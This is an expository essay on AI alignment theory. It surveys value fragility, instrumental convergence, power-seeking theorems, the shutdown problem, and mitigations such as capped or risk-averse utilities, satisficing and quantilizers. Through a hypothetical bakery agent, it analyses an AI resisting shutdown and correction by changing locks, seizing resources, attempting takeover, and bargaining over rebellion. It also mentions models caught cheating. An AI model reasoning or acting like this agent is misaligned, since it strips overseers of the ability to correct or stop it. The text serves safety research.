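Everyone in this debate agrees that objectives will be somewhat wrong, but they disagree about how much harm a small error would do. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by detailed human values will "contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but not boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings of discovery and love but not their connection to anything real, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover without having found anyone.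 A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that each of these minds lacks a whole component of value. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. An AI that learns from a lot of data makes smaller mistakes spread over many features, and image generators almost always give faces noses. Grace also notes that people's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so the target is a range of values. She says she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

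The town can be used to test both views, by giving the agent several imperfect objectives and letting it maximise each one:

| What the agent maximises | Cakes it settles on | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| ln c + ln a (correct) | 5 | 3.22 |
| ln c + 0.5 ln a | 6.67 | 3.10 |
| ln c + 0.1 ln a | 9.09 | 2.11 |
| c + 0.9a | 10 | falls without limit |
| c | 10 | falls without limit |

Halving the weight on clean air does the town very little harm, and an agent that gives air a tenth of its proper weight still leaves the town only slightly worse off than at the start. This supports Grace's view. But the objective $c + 0.9a$, which weights air nearly as much as cakes, is as destructive as leaving air out altogether. It lacks diminishing returns, so a unit of cakes counts for more than a unit of air even when there is hardly any air left. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes a similar point about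 how values are represented. Small changes to the representation usually have small effects, but one small change, putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, produces the worst possible outcome.

Another problem with the comparison to faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, while a maximiser looks for whatever scores highest. A model that is accurate about typical cases can be badly wrong about a few strange ones. A commenter on *But exactly how complex and fragile*, an earlier post by Grace, expects any maximiser to find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* considers learned values that probably match the true ones to within a set tolerance, across a sample of world states. This guarantee allows large errors in rare states, and a maximiser may seek out those states.

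Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), thinks extremal Goodhart is the closest thing to a formal argument that value is fragile. Two utility functions may agree across a small range of options but be unrelated across a vast one. If so, the best option by one is no better than a random option by the other. Carlsmith doesn't find this airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that the argument isn't specific to AI. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with blissful lives inside a simulation, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If slight differences are enough to destroy nearly all value, then most people's ideal futures would be worthless to most other people, and perhaps to themselves a few years later. Carlsmith doubts this, and thinks a great many people would create futures far better than one full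 of paperclips. Human values might converge after enough reflection, but he regards that as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Grace's earlier post adds that fragility matters most if an AI takes over suddenly and its values can never be changed. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct errors in their objectives faster than that influence grows. If the town notices the smog at $c = 6$ and can still change the agent's objective, it has lost only 0.04 points of welfare from the peak, compared with 3.2 at $c = 9.9$.

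## Why different objectives lead to the same means

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps to achieve another goal, as a baker wants flour to make cakes. Flour is useful for few objectives besides baking, but staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping one's objective unchanged help with almost any objective. Agents with very different objectives may therefore behave alike. A maximiser also usually has a reason to stop people from correcting its objective, which they can do only while it lets them.

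### Ten days in the bakery

Suppose the bakery agent can make 100 cakes a day for ten days, and each morning there is a 5% chance that the owner closes the shop for good. (These figures are invented too.) If the agent simply bakes, the chance that the shop is still open falls from 95% on the first day to about 60% on the tenth, and the expected total is

$$100 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{10}) \approx 762$$

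The agent could instead spend the first day making it impossible for the owner to close the shop, perhaps by changing the locks and putting the lease in its own name. It bakes nothing that day, and the owner may still close the shop that morning before the agent can act. If the owner doesn't, the agent has nine safe days, so it expects to bake 0.95 × 900 = 855 cakes. A maximiser therefore gives up a day's baking to stop the owner from being able to close the shop.

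The sum would be the same if the agent made 100 candles or 100 coins a day. It also doesn't depend on the agent fearing closure, because closure only means that the shop makes no more cakes. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, compares this to Aristotle's hypothetical necessity: once someone gives an AI system an end to pursue over a long period, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it.

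The agent has the same reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent closure. If there is again a 5% chance each morning that the owner switches it from cakes to bread, it stands to lose exactly as many cakes as it would from closure. Gaining resources can add even more cakes. If a day's work gets the agent a second oven and doubles its output from then on, it expects to make about 1,335 cakes, even though the owner can still close the shop.

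How far ahead the agent looks makes a great difference:

| Days that count | Expected cakes if it just bakes | Expected cakes if it first prevents closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0 |
| 7 | 573 | 570 |
| 8 | 640 | 665 |
| 10 | 762 | 855 |

An agent that counts only the first day's cakes leaves the owner alone, and so does one that counts a week's. An agent that counts eight days' cakes changes the locks. The choice also depends on the daily chance of closure. If that were 2%, even the ten-day agent would just bake, since it would expect 896 cakes if it only baked and 882 if it changed the locks.

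### Omohundro and Bostrom

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made the argument well known. The paper claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, so an AI with harmless goals may still be harmful. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Most such systems would also protect their utility functions, though the paper discusses exceptions that would have reason to change theirs.

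*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) puts forward two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Russell illustrates the case for self-preservation with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Together, the theses suggest that we could predict some of what a powerful AI will do even if we knew very little about its final goals.

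These arguments were informal, and the claim has obvious exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to be switched off. Several researchers have since tried to prove versions of the claim.

### Taking resources that pay for themselves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to each region's final state, and it always finds the best plan available. The key idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns every resource it uses and produces something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

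Suppose the bakery agent doesn't care what happens to a nearby orchard, and that cutting it down takes one barrel of fuel but provides firewood worth three barrels. The theorem implies that if the wood lets the agent make more cakes than it ever could without the wood, every optimal plan takes resources from the orchard. A further theorem shows that if the agent does care about the orchard, but the difference between the orchard's best and worst states is worth at most ten cakes to it, it will still take the wood when doing so gains it more than ten cakes.

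Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, and gives each region a weight. It can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to release a unit of energy, which it can spend to flip another bit. If it gives one region no weight, and there are enough zeros to fix elsewhere, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If it does value the region, it still interferes, setting bits to 1 and burning the rest until at most one 0 remains.

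"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a model to argue against the view that a powerful AI would ignore humans or trade with them. An agent with no preferences about the region where humans live would trade only as long as trade got it more than force would. The greater supply of energy elsewhere in space would not be enough to make it leave Earth alone, because it could take that energy and Earth's as well.

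Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems apply to an agent that actually finds the best plan. The model also puts the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent, so the model shows why such an agent would take resources much better than it shows why the agent would protect itself.

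### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The best-known power-seeking theorems are in a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. Thorstad (2026) explains and then criticises them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The theorems concern agents that collect rewards as they move between a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues ask what the agent would do under every possible shuffling of the rewards among the states, instead of assuming any particular rewards.

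In a simple invented example, an agent can either shut down, which is a state it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and stay in either one. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and a very patient agent goes to the state with a reward of 3. Of the six possible orders, two put the 3 on shutdown and four put it in the room, so twice as many orders lead the agent to stay on. If the room had 99 states, only one order in a hundred would lead it to shut down.

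The paper defines the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$R$ gives the reward for each state, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the current state, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals.

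Suppose the options from one state include a copy of all the options from another. Turner and colleagues prove that the first state has the greater power under at least as many shufflings of the rewards as the second does. If no other action leads to the states in question, moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one. Since shutdown leads nowhere else, agents in this model tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents which care a lot about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

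### The shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether an agent could be useful without interfering with its off-switch. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, never try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

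One theorem gives conditions under which an agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to influence the outcome. It assumes that the agent loses nothing by tampering, doesn't mind tampering as such, thinks at least one step ahead, and prefers better chances of getting what it prefers, along with some more technical conditions. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing. An agent that prefers to be shut down will try to cause it, which is also a problem for anyone who wants the agent to keep working.

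An agent that cares enough about its task to be useful will often care whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and, between two lives of equal length, prefers the one with more facts. It might find between 0 and 5 facts in a short life and between 0 and 5 in a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If its preferences are transitive and it can compare any two options, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. For example, if it were indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3, and also between that short life and a long life with 4, it would have to be indifferent between the two long lives, but it prefers the one with 4. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

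The remaining theorem covers cases where the agent has to give something up in order to tamper. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and one more idle step before shutdown makes no difference to it. It will then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow and get the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. The ten-day bakery agent makes this trade when it gives up a day's cakes to change the locks.

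Thornley considers two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could train an impatient agent, like the one that scores only the first day's cakes, but such an agent wouldn't order flour for tomorrow. They could also train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, but there are many ways to tamper. An agent that loses reward for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and could still build a decoy, mislead its owner or get another agent to block the button. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to outweigh a very large opportunity.

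An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the theorems serve as a checklist. Thornley has begun to explore the condition that an agent can compare any two options. An agent that violated this condition could have no preference between a short life and a long one, and slightly improving either would not give it a preference.

### Useful things and things worth pursuing

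Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would help many agents to the claim that many agents will pursue it. Gallow objects to this step in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail.

In the bakery example, a shop that nobody can close always makes more cakes, but the ten-day agent doesn't always try to prevent closure, because the attempt might fail. If the agent loses only the day's baking when it fails, it tries when its chance of success is above about 51%. If the owner responds to a failed attempt by closing the shop at once, that threshold rises to about 89%. An owner who can detect and punish tampering therefore has some protection, at least until the agent gets better at tampering.

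Thorstad identifies a third claim, on which the argument for catastrophe depends: that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He says that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument that moves from the usefulness of power to catastrophe must therefore show that an AI's other values would be too weak to restrain it.

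The cake counter has no other values, so only a low chance of success would stop it from acting on a plan such as taking over every bakery in the country. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may be misaligned to some extent, but wants an argument that they will be misaligned on this scale. He points out that language models have a good grasp of human morality. When he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence, since it shows only how a model answers when asked, and the models that METR caught cheating also disavowed cheating when asked.

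Thorstad (2024) makes a similar complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He says it is no surprise that an agent indifferent to humans would treat them badly. He also says that in the universe of bits, the designers choose the weights, so they could give the human region a large one, and resources would then flow towards it. A large weight would protect the region's resources, but the agent would still rearrange the region to suit its own utility function. If that function describes human welfare wrongly, a large weight could be worse for us than none.

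Thorstad's criticism of Turner and colleagues is more damaging. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. So either the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do. Thorstad also notes that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. We can learn about real systems from the shuffling only if training could easily have given them the shuffled values.

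The Dreamland objection refutes the idea that counting states shows how likely an AI is to resist shutdown. It doesn't affect the bakery calculation or Thornley's theorems, which start from an agent's preferences and don't depend on the number of states.

### Predicting an agent with unknown goals

Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires were drawn at random, and concludes that we could predict much less than Bostrom thought. In a one-off choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly biased towards options that leave less to chance. In his example, the probabilities of choosing the three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. When one choice leads to another, the agent is also biased towards keeping its desires and having more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival or resources. For example, if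 an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original thesis. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every result that another does and some more, a maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the maximiser is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it.

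Tarsney argues that survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it had died. He and Gallow disagree partly because Gallow lets the agent care about the difference between dying and living on idly, which makes the two results different.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For choices like these, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and hates the tenth should take the first option, which makes it certain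 to be happy, while the second gives it an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that wants only one of the ten should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Without knowing which kind of agent it is, we can't say which option it will take.

The thesis predicts most when nearly absolute power is within reach, since the ability to bring about almost anything would tempt nearly every maximiser. It predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Having power also doesn't have to disadvantage other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but he says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to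 worry about.

### Fetching cocoa

One counterargument is that instrumental goals carry limits that final goals lack. Someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake wouldn't mind if the oven melted after the cake was done. But if they have to get cocoa first, they will take care not to smash the eggs or wreck the oven in the process, because they still need both. An agent whose final goal was to get cocoa would have no reason to protect the eggs or the oven.

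A chef who bakes a cake for the sake of a restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will find them. Clean plates and counter space help with almost every dish. A chef who cared only about this one cake would grab them, but a chef who cares about the restaurant has a reason to leave them free for colleagues, because their colleagues need them too.

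But these limits protect only what serves the final goal. The chef has no reason to spare a taxi driver in another city, and the bakery agent will look after its ovens but still lock its owner out. A bolder version of the argument proposes an AI that has no final goal and treats all its goals as instrumental, and so avoids interfering with what most other agents need for their goals. Such an AI might also be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down. To build one, researchers would need an exact account of the limits that come with instrumental goals, and a way to train an AI to respect those limits without giving it a final goal.

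## What happens when the objective is capped or the agent does not aim for the maximum

The bakery agent goes after every bakery in the country for two reasons. Its count of cakes has no upper limit, and it always takes the plan with the highest expected count. The owner could change the count, either by giving no credit beyond a certain number or by making each extra cake worth less than the last. Or the owner could keep the count and have the agent aim for less than the maximum. The table rescores the six plans under two new ways of counting:

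| Plan | Credit for at most 100 cakes | Score of log₁₀(1 + cakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baking | 99 | 1.98 |
| Ordinary baking with spare ovens | 99.9 | 2.00 |
| Overnight baking without safety checks | 95 | 2.07 |
| Buying the town's flour on credit | 90 | 3.33 |
| Thimble-sized cakes | 99 | 3.96 |
| Trying to take control of every bakery in the country | 2 | 0.12 |

### A cap of 100 cakes

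Under the cap, the agent buys the spare ovens. The takeover drops from the best option to the worst, because a million cakes now count for no more than a hundred and the agent has only a 2% chance of getting them.

But the takeover comes last only because it would probably fail. If a more capable agent had a 99.95% chance of success, the takeover would be worth 99.95, slightly more than the spare ovens. The agent would then seize an entire industry to slightly raise its chance of producing a hundred cakes. A cap stops the agent from favouring unlikely plans with huge payoffs, but not harmful plans that are almost certain to work.

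The cap doesn't rule out thimble-sized cakes either. They score 99, the same as ordinary baking, and if they came out right 99.95% of the time, the agent would fill the day's orders with a hundred of them.

Once a hundred cakes are likely, the agent can raise its score only by making them more likely, and it will spend any amount of the owner's money to do so. Soares's broom, whose score cannot go above 1, keeps fetching water for the same reason. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it gains more by checking the count than by stopping. Bostrom points out that it can never fully rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them.

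Suppose the bakery agent is 99.9% sure that its hundred cakes are on the shelf, with a 0.1% chance that it made a mistake and the shelf is empty. Each recount halves the chance of an uncorrected mistake. The first recount adds 0.05 of an expected cake and the tenth adds about 0.0001. The agent still does the tenth, then looks for better cameras and more computers, because nothing else it could do would add anything.

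If the agent's score is capped at a hundred cakes and it already expects 99.9, it can gain at most another 0.1 of a cake, so it will reject any step with more than a 0.1% chance of losing all hundred. For example, it will leave the town's computers alone if seizing them is more likely than that to make the owner throw the cakes out. A capped agent therefore has a good reason not to provoke people, but only while they can still stop it.

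### Diminishing returns

With the logarithm, a million cakes score 6 and a hundred score 2, so the takeover is a bad bet because it offers only a 2% chance of tripling the score. The agent makes thimble-sized cakes instead. If it couldn't do that, it would buy up the town's flour, because the logarithm makes it more cautious about risk but no more considerate towards the neighbours.

The agent also becomes less cautious as its stock of cakes grows. Suppose it already has a million cakes in cold storage and would keep them if a new plan failed. Taking over the bakeries now offers a 2% chance of doubling its stock, which adds 0.0060 to its expected utility. The thimble plan offers a 99% chance of increasing its stock by 1%, which adds 0.0043. The agent therefore attempts the takeover, which it turned down when it had fewer cakes, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

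A logarithm grows slowly but has no ceiling, so a big enough prize can still make a gamble the better choice. For an agent starting with nothing, an even chance of 84 million cakes beats the thimble plan. At a 2% chance, the prize would need to be more than 10¹⁹⁸ cakes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone could still promise the agent that many cakes, even though no one could deliver them.

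### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer, pointing out that some finite reward would make the deal worthwhile however unlikely Pascal thinks payment is. Pascal hands over the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

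Suppose a stranger asks the bakery agent for its flour and promises cakes in return, and the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that the stranger will deliver. If the agent values outcomes by the number of cakes, a promise of more than 20 billion cakes beats its best plan. If it uses the logarithm of that number, the stranger has to promise a number of cakes with nearly four million digits, but can still write such a number in a few symbols. If the agent gives credit for at most 100 cakes, no promise is worth more than 0.0001 of a cake.

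One reply is that a promise should become less believable as it gets bigger. The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of any hypothesis in which one person can affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that someone who reasoned this way would have to reject such a hypothesis even when the evidence for it looked overwhelming.

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, an idea he traces to a remark by Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. This solves the mugger problem but doesn't rule out the takeover, since 2% isn't a very small probability. A cut-off high enough to exclude the takeover would also make the agent ignore the 1% chance that ordinary baking fails. Bounding the utility function avoids both difficulties, at least when the mugger offers a prize.

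### Paying an agent not to rebel

Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have bounded, diminishing returns to resources such as money and computing power. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over a coin flip for $100, which is worth $50 on average. This is meant as a safeguard in case developers get a system's goals wrong.

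Suppose a system wants paperclips, values resources in proportion to their quantity, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To make cooperation more attractive, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. They couldn't deliver that, and the system probably wouldn't believe them. If the value it places on additional resources falls steeply enough, a small share would persuade it to cooperate.

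The recommended utility function is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here $w$ is the agent's wealth, including the present value of future payments, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the returns diminish. Economists say this utility function has constant absolute risk aversion. The agent's utility stays below 1 however rich it gets.

With $\alpha$ at 0.01 per dollar, suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning everything and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. If the agent thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, it will cooperate when

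$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

An offer $x$ of $394 is enough. If the agent discounts future money at 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. An agent with an $\alpha$ ten thousand times smaller would want about $3.94 million, which could still be a reasonable price for the work of a superintelligence.

If the bakery agent scored cakes this way, with $\alpha$ at 0.01 per cake, the thimble plan would be worth 0.99, buying the flour 0.90 and the takeover 0.02. The logarithm ranks all six plans in the same order, but under this rule no prize, however large, can raise the takeover's score above 0.02. The ranking also stays the same if the agent already has a million cakes in storage, because the stored cakes shrink every difference between the plans by the same factor. The main advantage over the logarithm is that the agent doesn't take bigger risks as it grows richer.

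An agent can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. If its risk aversion $\alpha$ is 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so it cooperates. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.63 and cooperating 0.51, so it steals.

Losses cause a stranger problem because this function has an upper limit but no lower one. No gain can be worth more than 1, but falling to 2,000 below zero scores about −485 million. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a system that scores blue paperclips as gains and red ones as losses. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A mugger who can't tempt such a system with prizes could still try threats. A system that scored human welfare this way might even try to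 drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill advise against giving a risk-averse system the sole goal of maximising welfare, and suggest constraining any such goal with rules and instructions.

The scheme depends on the system believing that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it fails for an AI that is almost certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems and have them do safety research before such an AI exists.

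It also depends on training. For *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the formula above. They then trained four language models to behave without the description as they would with it. In one test question, a model with an imaginary $70,000 in the bank chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000. It loses its whole balance if the gamble it picks fails, and the formula favours the smaller prize.

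When the test format was changed, the best trained versions of two Qwen models followed the formula 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on answers to test questions did so 46% to 57% of the time. With two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. One Gemma model became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles close to the point where the formula rates accepting and declining equally. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, an unintended change.

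These choices involve imaginary money, and a chance to take over the world is a very different gamble. Dhoot and colleagues describe earlier work in which risk aversion learned at low stakes partially carried over to much larger payoffs. That is encouraging, but the proposal works only if risk aversion also carries over to a real chance of takeover, which nobody can safely test.

### Settling for good enough

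According to *The choice is yours*, an article about how people make decisions, the economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing", in a 1956 paper. People usually choose an option that is good enough without comparing them all.

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score passes a set threshold. Suppose the bakery agent is again scored by the number of cakes and accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 90. Ordinary baking passes with 99 and the takeover passes with 20,000. The other four plans also pass. The agent's choice among them may depend only on which one it thinks of first.

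A higher threshold makes the problem worse. At 100, the agent rejects ordinary baking, with or without spare ovens, but still accepts the other four plans. At 10,000, it accepts only the takeover.

One problem is that the threshold applies to an average. A commenter on the 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent with a target of nine paperclips. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips makes ten on average, so it meets the target. If the agent instead counts at most nine paperclips in each outcome before averaging, the plan is worth almost nothing.

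The bakery owner could combine the two ideas, giving credit for at most 100 cakes and accepting any plan worth at least 90. This works much better than either idea alone. The takeover scores 2 and fails. Ordinary baking scores 99 and passes, so the agent has no need to buy spare ovens or keep recounting. But the thimble plan, the unsafe night shift and the flour purchase also pass, and the agent has no reason to avoid them.

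The post argues that a satisficer able to improve itself may become a maximiser. Instead of following a complicated strategy to reach its target, it can turn itself into a maximiser, which then handles the details. A maximiser does at least as well by the same measure, unless other agents punish it for being one.

Another commenter gives an example in which the satisficer has to do this. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and can turn them down to get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total would be 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the nine to get ten, which would raise her expected total to nine and meet the target.

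Most satisficers aren't in Sally's position. An agent that already expects to reach its target can stay as it is, so the post's title is too strong. But nothing in the agent's objective counts against the change. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes this in terms of the choice rule. A satisficer can always pick the plan a maximiser would pick for its higher expected utility, but a maximiser can't accept a plan just because it is good enough. The satisficer would need some other reason to reject drastic plans.

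### Choosing from what a person might do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top few per cent of the distribution. This favours actions with high expected utility, but an action that people almost never take remains unlikely however well it scores.

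Suppose a human baker would choose among the six plans with the probabilities in the first column below. The 10% quantilizer sorts the plans by expected cakes and works down from the best until it has covered 10% of the baker's choices. That takes in every plan except ordinary baking. It then multiplies the baker's probabilities for those plans by ten:

| Plan | Human baker | 10% quantilizer | 1% quantilizer |
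|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baking | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary baking with spare ovens | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Overnight baking without safety checks | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| Buying the town's flour on credit | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| Thimble-sized cakes | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Trying to take control of every bakery | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| **Expected cakes** | **152** | **634** | **5,141** |

The guarantee is that no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the baker. In general, if $D(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$, and the quantilizer chooses from the top fraction $q$, then its own probability of taking that action satisfies

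$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

About ten in 100,000 human bakers would attempt a takeover, compared with about a hundred in 100,000 of the 10% quantilizers and all of the maximisers. If actions can cause harm but never have hidden benefits, the expected harm from using the quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from leaving the decision to the baker. This bound also covers harm that nobody thought of.

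The guarantee comes with a lower expected number of cakes. The 10% quantilizer expects to make about four times as many as the baker, but only a thirtieth as many as the maximiser. A smaller fraction raises the expected number and weakens the guarantee. The 1% quantilizer usually buys up the town's flour, and a 0.01% quantilizer would attempt the takeover every time. This trade-off matters most for tasks that people can hardly do at all. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a fraction of about one in a billion to have a good chance of finding such a plan. The guarantee then allows harmful plans to become a billion times as likely.

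A quantilizer protects well against bizarre plans, but it can turn an occasional human lapse into its usual practice. The human baker skips the safety checks 7% of the time, while the 10% quantilizer skips them 70% of the time, so failures of the unsafe night shift become ten times as frequent.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If the quantilizer makes a fresh choice every day, the daily multipliers compound. The chance of ten unsafe nights in a row is about three in a trillion for the baker and nearly 3% for the quantilizer, which is ten billion times higher. Having it choose one ten-day plan from the plans a person might follow would limit the increase to tenfold, but the quantilizer couldn't react to events during those ten days.

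A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to hand its decisions to a maximiser. Building a maximiser might produce many cakes, but if bakers practically never build one, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. All of this depends on the distribution being right. If it came from people who often took drastic action, the quantilizer would take drastic action even more often.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. There must be a limit on how much unscored good an action can do. Suppose ordinary baking keeps old customers company, which the town values highly but the count of cakes leaves out. That benefit could make up for the harm the baker's other plans do. The 10% quantilizer never chooses ordinary baking, so it causes more of the harm without providing the company. If unscored benefits have no limit,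 only exact imitation of the person has any guarantee.

Carey also tested small quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one of them, a pinball game, a player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. By the true measure, the quantilizers did better in all three games than systems trained to maximise the misleading score. A 1% quantilizer also clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human players at making a simulated one-legged robot hop. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these was pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of human games and could only approximate the ideal choice rule.

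*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a research programme on agents that don't maximise any utility function. One of its hypotheses is that designers must write the decision procedure into such an agent directly rather than let it emerge from training. A quantilizer written as a program meets this requirement, but a language model trained to act like one might not.

### Limits on time and scope

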